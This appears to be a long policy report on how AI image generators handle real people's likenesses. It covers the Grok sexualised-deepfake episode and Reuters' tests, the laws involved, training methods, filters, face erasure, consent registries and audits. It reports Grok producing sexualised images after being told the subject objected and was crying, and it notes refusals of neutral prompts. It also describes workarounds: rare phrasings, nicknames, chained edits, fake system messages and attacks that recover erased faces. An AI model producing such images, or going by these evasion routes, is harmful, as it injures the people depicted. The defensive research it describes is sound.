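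The first two estimates differ partly because the Center counted men and children, and partly because Conger and colleagues were deliberately conservative. The Center also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the count as 12,995 of 20,000, so the Center's overall figure of 65% has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points if the sample was random. The Center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it rests on only 101 pictures. Sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

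These totals count sexualised pictures, whether or not the people shown had consented. A smaller study of about 500 posts, by a PhD researcher at Trinity College Dublin, addresses consent more directly. Nearly three-quarters of the posts were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors, according to The Guardian.

Complaints would have revealed very little of this. X told the Commissioner that it had removed 126 posts by March 6 after reports from users in Canada, where it has about 8.8 million daily users. xAI said it had no reliable way to count the images from Grok's separate app and website.

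### When the user says the subject refused

Nine Reuters reporters told Grok that the people in their photos hadn't consented, but Grok usually sexualised the photos anyway. The first round of tests began on January 14, the day xAI says it extended its block to every version of Grok. In that round, 45 of 55 prompts produced sexualised images.

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that in 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters also warned Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they said that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. One reporter said that a colleague had been abused as a child and definitely didn't consent. Grok made the pictures, and it made more after the reporter said that the colleague had seen them and was crying. Grok called a request inappropriate in only seven replies in the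 whole test.

Reuters couldn't tell why the success rate fell from 82% in that round to 67% in the second, two weeks later. Even if nothing had changed and both sets of prompts were equally hard, a gap that large would arise by chance at least one time in ten. Reuters also didn't report any matching requests without the warnings. The test therefore shows that a stated refusal usually didn't stop Grok, but not whether it had any effect.

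A user's statement that the subject refused deserves far more weight than a ticked box claiming permission, because a user who wants the picture has good reason to claim permission but no reason to invent an objection. Suppose that 2% of users without permission say the subject refused, while only 0.1% of users with permission say so, perhaps as a joke. The statement then multiplies the odds that consent is absent by 20. An operator should treat it as decisive for anything sexual or humiliating.

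A system can't rely mainly on users to disclose that the subject objects, because most abusers will say nothing. ChatGPT refused one of Reuters' prompts, as did the other rivals tested, and its reply cited the lack of consent. But *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a WIRED report that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photos down to bikinis. If a system refuses only when users admit that the subject objects, they will soon learn to leave that out.

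An objection from the person in the photo is even better evidence. On January 5, a woman replied to a sexualised image of herself by telling Grok to delete it and saying she hadn't given permission. A chatbot that answers in public threads could check for such replies before editing the same person's photo again.

### Canada's finding

In a report published on June 11, 2026, the Canadian Commissioner applied the country's private-sector privacy law to the Grok images. The Commissioner found that a deepfake is personal information about the person it appears to show, even though what it shows is false. The companies needed express consent because sexualised deepfakes are sensitive, can cause serious harm, and are not what people expect when they post a holiday photo. The companies had no process for obtaining that consent.

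X and xAI replied that users are primarily responsible for what they generate. The Commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business. That seems right because, although the user chooses the photo, only the operator can decide whether the tool will undress the person in it.

The Commissioner accepted that verifying consent might be impractical on a general-purpose platform, but said the companies should still have had robust safeguards to prevent sexualised deepfakes where consent "is not, and likely cannot, be verified". xAI had rated the risk of occasional sexualised deepfakes as low in its own privacy assessment. The Commissioner's reasoning supports limiting edits rather than relying on users to attest to consent, because an operator that can't find out whether someone agreed to a sexual picture shouldn't make it.

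The companies disagreed with the findings and declined to suspend Grok's image generator, though they promised outside audits. The Commissioner considered the complaint well-founded and still unresolved, because the companies hadn't shown that their new safeguards worked. The report deals only with sexualised deepfakes, so it doesn't settle what consent is needed for a party picture.

### From celebrities to acquaintances

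A Canadian order to xAI would not affect someone who edits a photo on their own computer. Cui and colleagues studied 4chan posts from early 2026 and found that more than 40% of the fake sexual images came from Stable Diffusion models, which anyone can download, and about two-thirds of the videos came from Wan, another open model. Such tools can also take several photos of one person. Wu and colleagues note that Alibaba's open Qwen-Image 2.1 accepts up to ten reference images.

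People who weren't celebrities appeared in 55.8% of the fakes, compared with only 4.7% in earlier research. For videos, the share was 60.3%. Requests for non-celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one, so many people apparently wanted pictures of someone they knew.

Some of this increase reflects where the researchers looked. MrDeepFakes, a large site that earlier work examined, allowed only celebrity targets, while 4chan has no such rule. The researchers also used an AI system to identify celebrities, and it was right on 88 of 100 test images. The shift is probably real, since one photo is now enough, but the two percentages don't measure its size.

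Private people also depend on strangers choosing not to make fakes of them, which the totals don't show. The most active 4chan user produced 780 of the fakes, so someone with no technical skill could post a classmate's photo and wait for a volunteer to make one.

### Laws on sexual images

In the US, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It doesn't cover making or possessing such images of adults. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Some states go further. According to Mai and colleagues, Minnesota's HF 1606 prohibits services from letting users undress an identifiable person in images, unless doing so requires substantial skill from the user.

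The law in England and Wales covers more stages of intimate image abuse. Mai and colleagues explain that sharing intimate images without consent, or threatening to, is an offence whether the images are real or synthetic. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added an offence of creating them, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 criminalised tools made for that purpose. Platforms have separate duties under the Online Safety Act. In September the regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. In mid-October it was still posting updates on its investigation of Grok.

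The newest rule is the EU's ban on nudification apps, which applies from December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It prohibits selling or using an AI system that makes realistic material of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban also covers systems that aren't dedicated undressing apps. Providers must have adequate technical safeguards before they put a system on the market (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The Commission hasn't yet settled what counts as adequate, because its draft guidelines are open for comment until January 8, 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan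 samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

None of these laws clearly forbids the picture of the colleague in swimwear. The American and European definitions centre on nudity and sexual acts. English law also covers some images of people in underwear, so the picture's legality is less certain there. An operator that set no limits beyond the law could probably make the picture in most places.

### Making photos harder to edit

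People can also try to protect a photo before they post it. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, add small changes to a photo's pixels that interfere with editing models. When such a model draws a new picture, each patch of it takes information from patches of the uploaded photo, with numerical weights that determine how much comes from where. VETO adjusts the pixels to maximise

H(A^(c→x)) + H(A^(x→c)), where H(A) = −Σ Aᵢⱼ log Aᵢⱼ

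Here x is the photo, c is the picture in progress, and Aᵢⱼ is the weight that patch i gives to patch j. H is the entropy, which is high when the weights are spread widely. The model then draws a little from every patch and can't pick out the face. The method doesn't require guessing what an attacker will request.

The researchers tested it on 300 editing tasks, with an AI model judging whether each edit succeeded. On the open editor FLUX.2, the success rate fell from 81% to 3.3%, although no colour value changed by more than 4 steps out of 255. On a second editor, FIBO-Edit, the rate fell from 58% to 10% with changes of up to 12 steps. Protection designed for one version of FLUX.2 also worked on four related versions.

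These are impressive results under favourable conditions. The person protecting the photo needs full access to the editing model, so the tests covered only open models, not hosted services such as Grok. The harmful tasks involved defamation and graphic violence and had no separate category for undressing. Cropping or ordinary JPEG compression can substantially weaken the protection. Even with a sturdier version that made changes of up to 8 steps, edits still succeeded at 55% of the unprotected rate after compression and resizing similar to that used by social networks.

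Even perfect protection wouldn't cover photos that people have already posted or photos that their friends post without it. Like an opt-out, it also requires potential victims to do the work. And it blocks harmless edits as well as harmful ones, so a family with only a protected copy of a portrait might be unable to restore it. Protection is worth offering to people who face a particular threat, but operators still need to check requests.

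### An order of checks

An operator should begin with what it can see in the photo and the request, and rely on the user's word only when little depends on it. For an uploaded photo, that suggests this order:

1. Refuse any sexualised edit if the person looks as though they might be under 18, or is a child in the photo, whatever the user says.
2. Compare the requested picture with the upload. If it would expose more of the person's body, sexualise them or degrade them, refuse unless the person has confirmed their consent through a live check.
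3. Look for an objection in the conversation, the surrounding thread or a consent registry. If there is one, refuse to put the person in any new scene.
4. Allow repairs, colour correction and slight movements such as a smile without asking for evidence.
5. For new scenes, require an attestation, refuse plausible fakes of misconduct or speech, and label the result.
6. Apply the first two checks again to the finished picture, because a prompt that says "floss" may get past a text filter.

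The swimwear picture fails the second check because the colleague is fully dressed in the upload. It fails whatever box the user ticks and whether or not they admit to anything. If the colleague wants the picture, they can confirm it themselves. This will annoy some couples who are joking about a holiday, but a few minutes' delay is much less serious than the harm the colleague could suffer.

The grandmother's photo passes at the fourth check because the edit exposes nothing and nobody has objected. The operator doesn't need to know whether she is dead or whether the user is her grandson.

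If the user then wants to see her dancing at his wedding, he reaches the fifth check, where Sora's attestation would require him to declare that she had agreed. He can't honestly do that. The attestation should offer a second option for close relatives of someone who has died, so that he doesn't have to lie to get a picture that most families would welcome.

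## How each policy could be trained into a model

How well training can enforce a policy depends largely on where the model can find the relevant facts. A model can estimate the grandmother's age from her photo, but it can't tell from the photo whether she would have agreed to dance at a wedding.

Gender and apparent age are partly visible, though software makes mistakes in estimating both. Training data contains some evidence of who is famous, but the faces a model has memorised don't reliably show this. The request usually makes clear what the picture will show, but not where it will end up.

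A request doesn't show whether the person depicted has consented, and consent can be withdrawn at any time. Suppose an operator trains a model in March on a list of everyone who has agreed, and one of them withdraws permission in April. The model will keep treating that person as willing until someone retrains it. Training can teach a model how to act on permission, but the system has to look up the current permission and supply it with each request.

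### A training recipe

The steps below train the language model that decides which requests reach the image generator. They are the same for every policy, but the rules and labels differ.

The operator first writes the rule in terms of facts that can be checked. *PolicyShiftGuard* describes a filter built this way. Three AI models answered yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it showed a celebrity's face. They agreed 97.5% of the time, and a majority vote settled the rest. Short rules written in code then turned the answers into decisions. For example, a policy for stock photos blocked every celebrity face, while one for a creative tool allowed them. An operator using this method can change its policy and relabel every case without anyone looking at the images again.

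The rule must also cover cases where facts are missing. PolicyShiftGuard counts an unknown answer as "no", but for consent, that choice determines whether the policy is opt-in or opt-out.

Next, the operator generates small groups of cases, where the cases in each group differ in only one factor. If every permitted example showed a friend and every forbidden one a politician, the model could learn to recognize politicians and ignore permission. The faces can be synthetic, so training needn't use real people's likenesses. The table gives three cases for each policy, labelled according to that policy's rule even where the result seems unfair.

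| Policy | First case | Second case | Third case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Dana on a beach, with verified permission for holiday scenes: fulfil | Same picture, no permission on record: refuse and offer to ask Dana | Same picture, no permission on record, but the user writes "Dana said yes": refuse and offer to ask Dana |
| Opt-out | The billionaire's monologue in a cloned voice, no objection on record: fulfil | Same audio, verified objection to voice cloning: refuse | Same objection, but the user wants only text: fulfil |
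| Fame (no realistic images of famous people) | Realistic picture of the prime minister asleep: refuse | Cartoon of the same scene: fulfil | Realistic picture of a little-known councillor asleep: fulfil |
| Gender (no bare-chested women) | Male athlete shirtless: fulfil | Female athlete in the same pose, also shirtless: refuse | Female athlete in the same pose, in a sports top: fulfil |
| Age (no realistic images of minors) | Realistic concert poster of a 16-year-old singer: refuse | Same poster, singer aged 19: fulfil | Drawn poster of the 16-year-old: fulfil |
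| Use (no plausible, realistic fakes) | Realistic video of the prime minister asleep in parliament: refuse | Realistic video of the prime minister asleep on a dragon's hoard: fulfil | Cartoon of the prime minister asleep in parliament: fulfil |

A model that only memorised such labels would handle new requests poorly, so the operator also trains it to reason from the written rule. In a common method, described in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a strong "teacher" model receives the policy and a request, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. The operator trains a "student" model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone. The student learns to recall the relevant rule, so the operator needn't attach the whole policy to every request. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*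 (2025), the original version of this method added a round of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and outperformed earlier methods.

A student trained this way may keep following an old policy after the operator changes it. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) describes an alternative in which the model consults the written rules while it answers. The model first works towards a helpful answer, then applies the safety rules, and finally checks its reasoning against every rule. This requires no retraining, so it suits a policy that the operator is still revising.

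In preference training, the model sees two answers to one request, a refusal and a fulfilment, and learns to prefer the one that matches the label. Both kinds of mistake need a penalty, because a model penalised only for wrongful compliance could score perfectly by refusing everything. Let *a* be the penalty for a wrongful refusal, *b* the penalty for a wrongful compliance, and *p* the estimated probability that the policy forbids the request. Refusing then costs (1 − *p*)*a* on average and complying costs *pb*, so the model should refuse when

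p > a / (a + b)

If the penalties for wrongly complying and wrongly refusing are equal, the model should refuse when a violation is more likely than not. If the penalty for wrongly undressing a colleague is 99 times the penalty for wrongly refusing, the threshold falls to a 1% chance of a violation. An operator can set different penalties for different kinds of request, so the same model can be strict about sexual edits and relaxed about cartoons.

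In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent excessive refusals while training OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini to put trusted instructions first. They included harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as one about a password that wasn't confidential, and counted refusal as failure. The model's score on such requests rose from 79% to 100%, but it did slightly worse on a separate test of excessive refusal, falling from 91% to 90%. Such requests are worth including in training, but they may not prevent wrongful refusals of requests unlike them.

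Finally, the operator should test the model on people, names and phrasings that were absent from training. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) shows why with a system that finds what a phrase describes in a picture. Developers trained the system to refuse phrases about traits a picture can't show, such as religion or nationality. On 4,317 real photographs, it refused 99.7% of the time for phrases from its refusal training, 62% for phrases held back from that training, and 12.5% for entirely new phrases. It wrongly refused 1.2% of ordinary phrases.

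Image generators can have the same weakness. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes models trained to refuse pictures of feet. They usually refused prompts that mentioned "feet", but only one ever refused prompts that used the rare expression "secondary balance units". A user who can't get a picture of a minister by name may likewise try a nickname, and the operator can't list every nickname in advance.

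### Verified permission and a user's claim

Anyone can type "Dana said it's fine", so the model must give this less weight than a record the system has checked. Developers already rank the sources of a model's instructions. The operator's system message comes first, followed by the app developer, the user, and material from tools, such as web pages. Guo and colleagues express this ranking mathematically. The model starts with the set of all possible answers, B₀. Each source *i*, from most to least trusted, allows a set of answers Cᵢ, and

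Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ

unless that would leave no answer at all, in which case the model ignores source *i*. A less trusted source can therefore narrow what a more trusted one allows, but it can't widen it. The same principle works for consent. If the record permits beach scenes but the user mentions that Dana hates them, the model should refuse. If there is no permission on record, nothing the user writes can create it.

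To teach this policy, the operator puts the person's consent record in the system message and varies the record and the user's claim independently. Some training cases should contain an expired permission, a permission for someone else, or a user message disguised as a system record.

Guo and colleagues tested their model against attacks that included fake system messages. During training, a second model repeatedly revised its attacks on their model, and a short program graded each response. Average resistance across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, the model resisted 88.2% of attempts, up from 63.8%.

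That is too many if the model is the only protection for a colleague's photo. An ordinary program should also block the image generator whenever a required permission is missing, regardless of the language model's output. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol that records a person's authorisation with a cryptographic signature and rejects actions without one. An attacker may still fool the model, but the model can't then act without authorisation. Dana's phone could similarly sign a permission that names a friend, a use and an expiry date. The operator can check the signature offline, but that won't show whether Dana has since withdrawn permission. The permission should expire quickly, or the system should also check a live list of withdrawals.

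An uploaded licence needs the same care. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes an authenticated permission checker, which the operator has told the model to obey, from a document containing a claim of authority. The artist's signed licence that Google's filter reportedly ignored would count only as a claim until someone verified it and added it to the record.

Permission can also come from a guardian, an agent, a studio or an estate, and they may disagree. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that current models learn fewer than five levels of trust and may not generalise to more. The registry should therefore resolve these conflicts and send the model one answer.

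### Filters that read the policy

Operators usually have to retrain an ordinary filter when their policy changes. A policy-reading classifier receives the current rules along with the content, so operators can change its decisions by editing the rules.

The *PolicyShiftGuard* researchers trained theirs in two stages. In the first, it saw 3,000 examples with the order and labels of the policies shuffled, so it couldn't rely on their position. In the second, it saw 1,908 pairs, each with one image under a rule that blocked it and a rule that allowed it. The training penalty for each pair included

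max(0, m − [s(block | strict rule) − s(block | lenient rule)])

where *s* is the filter's score for blocking and *m* is a required margin. This penalty disappears only when the strict rule produces a score at least *m* higher than the lenient one.

The larger version scored 72.1 out of 100 on the paired test, compared with 4.8 for its base model and 45.5 for GPT-5.4. Removing the pair penalty reduced its F1 score, which balances missed violations against false alarms, from 76.9 to 59.2. The improvement therefore depended on comparing the pairs, not just on having more examples. The filter takes about 0.16 seconds per decision, fast enough to check every upload.

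Training the filter to write out its reasoning lowered its F1 score to 64.6, which seems to be evidence against the recipe above. But reasoning raised the paired score of a larger, general-purpose Qwen model from 18.6 to 29.8, though its response time rose from 0.12 to 13 seconds. So short, direct answers may suit a small filter that checks everything, with slower reasoning reserved for ambiguous requests.

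Training on other policies may not prepare a filter for an opt-in policy. The filter was right on 90.6% of privacy cases under policies it had trained on, but on only 15.3% under a new policy that blocked every image *unless* it showed an identity document or bank card. An opt-in rule has the same form, because it blocks a likeness unless there is permission. The privacy rules in training had all blocked things that were present, so the filter had no training examples of the reverse. Gemini 3 Flash got 92% of the same cases right, so models can follow such a rule. An operator planning an opt-in policy should include "block unless" rules in training and supply the permission record as an input, because the image doesn't contain it.

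Text needs its own classifier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two downloadable models, released in October 2025, that label content under whatever policy a developer supplies. They could check the text of the billionaire's monologue, but they can't read images. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for nuanced subjects, for developers with few labelled examples, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed. They are far from reliable, though: Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger one scored 46.3% on OpenAI's multi-policy test, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5.

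### Erasing a person from an image model

Filters leave a person's face in the generator's weights. Erasure retrains the generator so that it can no longer draw that person. Early methods, from around 2023, mostly redirected the person's name to something else. Xiang and colleagues tested whether one of these methods, ESD, could erase Taylor Swift. Ordinary prompts still produced her 38% of the time, and two attacks that searched for better prompts succeeded 98% of the time.

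A 2025 method called STEREO also trained against such attacks and reduced the success rate of all the text-based ones to zero. But an attack that worked backwards from images instead of using text still recovered her face 94% of the time, because STEREO had broken the connection between words and the face without removing the face from the model.

Xiang and colleagues' own method, VisualErase, trains on pictures. They took 50 images of Swift and replaced her face with an invented one, keeping the pose, clothing and scene. The generator makes pictures by starting with noise and repeatedly predicting what noise to remove. Let *z* be an original picture in the generator's internal code, *z′* the edited picture and *ε* random noise. A noisy version of the original is *zₜ* = *αz* + *σε*, where *α* and *σ* set the proportions of picture and noise. The researchers trained the generator to predict

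ε′ = (zₜ − αz′) / σ

as the noise in *zₜ*. Removing *ε′* turns the noisy picture of Swift into the picture with the invented face. They trained it both with and without captions, so that the change wouldn't depend on her name. They also penalised changes in how the generator handled the edited pictures, to preserve its other abilities.

Afterwards, ordinary prompts never produced images of Swift, and none of seven attacks succeeded more than 8% of the time. The text-free attack's success rate fell to 6%. The researchers judged that all eight apparent successes of the text-based attacks were mistakes by the celebrity-recognition software. Image quality hardly changed.

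These results are strong, but they cover only one very famous person on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Erasing a painter's style, with the same number of training steps, took 14.2 minutes on a high-end processor. At that rate, erasing a million people one at a time would take about 27 years, and the paper doesn't test how well a model works after many erasures.

Erasure also can't adapt to changes in consent. If Swift later licensed her likeness, the operator would need another version of the model. Erasure would also make satirical cartoons of her impossible. *ReVision* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that it offers little protection when a user uploads a photo, because the generator can reconstruct the face from it. Erasure best suits people whom a model has already memorised and who want a lasting block on every depiction.

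### Replacing a recognised face

Singh and colleagues leave the generator unchanged and edit its output. In their system, an AI model compares the finished picture with a written policy, draws a box around anything forbidden and proposes a replacement. A second model then makes the change inside the box. Without the box, an edit meant to replace Brad Pitt also altered the man beside him.

When the system edited images of Pitt, Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Elon Musk, a celebrity detector's confidence in the original identity fell from 0.87–1.00 to 0.00. But the system has to recognise a famous person before it can replace them. It detected public figures in 82.9% of the relevant images with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 61.5% with GPT-4o and 60.4% with a smaller Qwen model. GPT-4o declined to analyse 40 images of public figures, which lowered its detection rate.

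Human testers recognised forbidden content in about 96% of judgements on original images and 15% on edited ones. The figure for edited images fell to 10% when the researchers excluded generic descriptions such as "superhero". These tests also covered weapons, nudity and fictional characters. If the 10% figure held for public figures, the Gemini version would leave about a quarter of them recognisable, mostly because it failed to detect them.

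Replacement can keep a group photo usable when one wedding guest objects, if the system can match that guest to a record. It is less useful for satire, because a joke about the prime minister loses its point when a random politician appears instead. The operator should tell the user about the change. Replacement also adds a delay, since detection took a median of 7.2 seconds with Gemini and each replacement took another one or two.

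### Matching faces against a consent registry

To apply a person's recorded choice to a photo, the system has to find the right record. Comparing the face with everyone in the registry runs into the same problem as an opt-out list: with a million people enrolled and one false match per million comparisons, about 63% of uploads showing an unenrolled person would match somebody. With one per hundred million, the figure is

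1 − (1 − 0.00000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1%

For a photo of ten unenrolled wedding guests, the chance of at least one false match would be about 9.5%, even at the better rate.

Even if the software wrongly matches only 1% of uploads that don't show an enrolled person, most of its matches can be wrong. Suppose one upload in a hundred shows an enrolled person and the software recognises 95% of those. Of 10,000 uploads, it would match about 95 correctly and 99 falsely. The operator could require a closer resemblance, but the software would then miss more enrolled people, especially in old or badly lit photos. False matches may also be more common for some demographic groups. In 2019 NIST found that false-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100.

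Under an opt-out policy, a false match blocks a picture that should be allowed. Under an opt-in policy, a system that mistakes a stranger for someone who lets everyone use their face may allow a picture the stranger hasn't agreed to.

An opt-in system can avoid searching the whole registry. When a user wants to put Dana in a picture, Dana can send permission, and the system can compare the photo with Dana's record alone. At one false match per million comparisons, a stranger's photo then has a one-in-a-million chance of passing, however many people have enrolled. An opt-out system can't rely on this method, because a user with a stranger's photo has no reason to say who it shows. Face matching therefore works much better for opt-in systems than for opt-out systems, which have to search the whole registry.

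A large registry is also a privacy risk. If each face record contains 512 four-byte numbers, a million records take up about two gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. A thief with compatible software could use the records to identify people in other photos, and the victims couldn't change their faces as they would a password. Governments might also demand access to the registry to identify protesters.

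Searching every upload against a consent registry also means analysing the faces of people who never enrolled and may not have consented. Illinois law requires companies to get written permission before collecting scans of face geometry, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that law over photo tagging. EU law generally forbids using biometric data to identify people without their explicit consent or another specific legal ground.

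Checking one record at a time reduces this risk. Dana's phone could store the face record inside the signed permission and send it only when a friend makes a request. The operator could then delete the record after the comparison, so no company would need a central database of faces.

People who object could register specific photos instead of their faces. StopNCII, a service launched in 2021, creates a digital fingerprint of an intimate image on the person's device, and participating platforms look for matches without receiving the image. A generator could check uploads in the same way, but this wouldn't protect a photo the person doesn't know about.

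### Comparing the policies

| Policy | Information needed | Ease of updating | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Verified permission for this person and use | Immediate, if the system checks a live record | Refuses willing people who haven't registered |
| Opt-out | Verified objections, linked to names or faces | Quick for a live list, slow for erasure | Depicts people who didn't know they could object |
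| Fame | A list of famous people, or a model that recognises them | Easy to edit a list, hard to keep it complete | Misses local figures and blocks lookalikes |
| Gender | A guess from the picture or name | Easy to rewrite, but the filter may keep old biases | Misclassifies people, especially trans people |
| Age | An age estimate or proof of age | Easy to change the threshold | Blocks young adults and passes some teenagers |
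| Use | The request, its context and the finished content | Easy to rewrite, but needs new paired examples | Mistakes jokes for deception, or the reverse |

Training helps most with use-based rules, because recognising a plausible fake or a degrading edit takes judgement that a database can't supply. Consent rules depend more on a reliable lookup than on a capable model. An operator that combines the two should keep them separate, so that it can update a person's permission without retraining the model, or train the model to recognise satire better without replacing the registry.

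### Models that anyone can download

Live records, filters and face replacement run on the operator's computers, so none of them comes with a downloaded open-weight model. If Dana withdraws permission, the developer can't enforce that on a copy that never contacts its servers. Including a list of objectors' faces with the model wouldn't solve this, because users could ignore the list, and everyone who downloaded it would receive the objectors' biometric data.

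The developer can leave people's pictures out of the training data, erase faces from the model before release, or train the model to refuse. These measures suit fixed rules, such as a ban on sexualising children, much better than permissions that change. Users can also reverse them. They can retrain a model to stop refusing, and an add-on made from about 20 photos may restore an erased face. VisualErase's low recovery rates don't rule this out, because none of the seven attacks retrained the generator on new photos of Swift.

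## How each policy could be audited

The public can't look through a company's consent registry, so an outside auditor has to check whether the company keeps its promises. The auditor can send requests to a hosted service as an ordinary user would and examine the results. But the written policy has to be precise enough for the auditor to identify violations. If the service refuses to paint a senator, for example, the auditor can't call the refusal a mistake without knowing whether the policy allows the painting.

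### What an auditor has to establish

The auditor needs to check whether the model follows its written policy, and whether it does so equally well for different people. The auditor must count both wrongful refusals and wrongful compliance as failures.

A single overall score can hide wrongful refusals. If half the images in a test break the policy, a filter that blocks every image gets an F1 score of about 67 out of 100. *PolicyShiftGuard* reports that one small Qwen model had an F1 score of 61.0 but scored 2.4 on the paired measure, which requires the right answer under both a strict and a lenient policy. Auditors should send most of their requests in pairs and report both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals.

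Refusals can be easy to miss. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in image generators, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2 returned nothing for 44.0% of prompts about race, including neutral ones such as a request about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. *IMPLICIT-Bench* notes that the model's average bias score was therefore based on a different mix of prompts from its rivals' scores. An auditor who leaves out blank results would also be comparing models on different prompts.

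The measured refusal rate also depends on how many times auditors try each prompt. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* counted a DALL·E 3 prompt as refused only if it failed on every one of up to 25 attempts. If the model refused a prompt 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, the prompt would count as refused after 25 attempts only 7% of the time (0.9²⁵). The first attempt better reflects what an ordinary user experiences, and repeated attempts show what a persistent abuser can get.

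The audit also needs people to judge the pictures. People who checked PolicyShiftGuard's cases without seeing the answers were right 88–90% of the time, so at least two people should grade each result. The auditor should also publish how often they disagreed.

### Testing consent with volunteers

If auditors recruit the people in the pictures, they can know which requests the service should allow in a consent test. Suppose 40 volunteers each let one friend put them in holiday scenes. The service should make a beach picture when the friend asks for one, but refuse to show the volunteer at a political rally. It should also refuse a stranger who asks for the beach picture.

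Next, the volunteers narrow their permission, perhaps to exclude alcohol, and later withdraw it. After each change, the friend repeats a newly forbidden request every five minutes until the service refuses it. The auditor should publish the longest delay as well as the median, because a short median can hide one volunteer whose withdrawal never took effect. The test should cover every app, website and developer interface. According to xAI, its January block on sexualised deepfakes reached Grok's app and website six days after it reached the Grok account on X.

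An audit of an opt-in policy should include some volunteers who never enrol, because Sora's opt-in rule failed for people who hadn't signed up. Identical twins would be a particularly hard test if one agreed and the other didn't. Auditors should also send the same request with and without a claim of consent, such as "she said yes", and with and without a report of refusal, such as "he told me he doesn't want this". Reuters' test of Grok didn't include such matched requests.

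An opt-out policy is harder to test by name because most volunteers are people the model can't draw. The auditor needs some moderately famous volunteers whose faces the model has learned. Alper and colleagues' method can help find them without a reference photo, by checking whether a name keeps producing the same face. Once the service has drawn a volunteer, that person opts out and the auditor times how long the service keeps producing pictures of them. The service should still be able to draw other people who share the volunteer's name.

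Testing the model can't reveal whether people know they may object. For that, the auditor would have to survey the public.

### Fame, gender and age

To test a fame rule, an auditor needs people at every level of fame. Alper and colleagues' sample is a useful model, but it came from English Wikipedia, and 938 of its 1,269 people were white. An auditor could instead rank people separately in countries such as Sri Lanka, Brazil, Nigeria and the US, using local news coverage and page views in local languages. Sampling evenly from each ranking would show whether a cricketer famous in Sri Lanka gets the same treatment as an equally prominent American quarterback.

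The auditor should request mild pictures, such as the person reading a newspaper on a train, because the people named haven't volunteered. The auditor should also pair each real name with a similar invented one. If the service refuses both equally often, something other than fame is probably causing the refusals. When the service produces a picture, the auditor has to check whether it resembles the person, since a picture of a stranger doesn't break a rule about likenesses.

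To test how a policy treats gender, a photographer could take pictures of male and female volunteers of similar ages in the same pose, T-shirt and lighting. The volunteers should include trans and non-binary people, whose gender software often misclassifies. The auditor would then submit each photo with the same requests, ranging from "put this person in a business suit" to "put this person in swimwear". Each request should get the same answer for every volunteer, except where the written policy calls for different answers by gender.

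An audit that counts only refusals can miss differences in the images themselves, even when refusal rates are equal across groups. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) tested three image editors on a balanced set of portraits and found that they lightened skin in 62–71% of their outputs. They lightened 72–75% of Indian and Black portraits but only 44% of white ones. The edits changed the apparent race of 14% of the Indian subjects and 1% of the white subjects. A gender audit should likewise check whether the service gives women tighter clothes or younger faces without being asked.

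Auditors can test an age rule by recruiting volunteers who have proved they are aged 18 to 30 and measuring how often the service mistakes them for minors. Only bodies with legal authority to do so should test how the service treats pictures of minors.

### Satire, deception and the dead

To test a use-based rule, an auditor should pair a joke with a deception that resembles it as closely as possible. For example, the auditor could request a realistic image of the prime minister asleep on a dragon's hoard and another, in the same style, of the prime minister asleep in parliament. To check for political bias, the auditor would send the same pairs of requests for politicians from each major party, matched by office, fame and age. Age matters because viewers may be more likely to believe that an 80-year-old fell asleep in parliament.

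Because the auditor can't just declare which pictures are deceptive, a panel with varied politics could look at each one without its caption and decide whether it shows a real event. If the auditor sets the threshold in advance, for example by counting a picture as deceptive when a fifth of the panel thinks the event is real, the company can't dispute that threshold after seeing the results.

Wu and colleagues recommend testing a series of edits instead of single prompts. A user might start with a picture of a dragon's hoard, then ask the model to remove the dragon, replace the gold with green benches and add some bored colleagues. Each request looks harmless, but the model should refuse to make the final picture. The auditor should keep these pictures off social media and delete them after grading.

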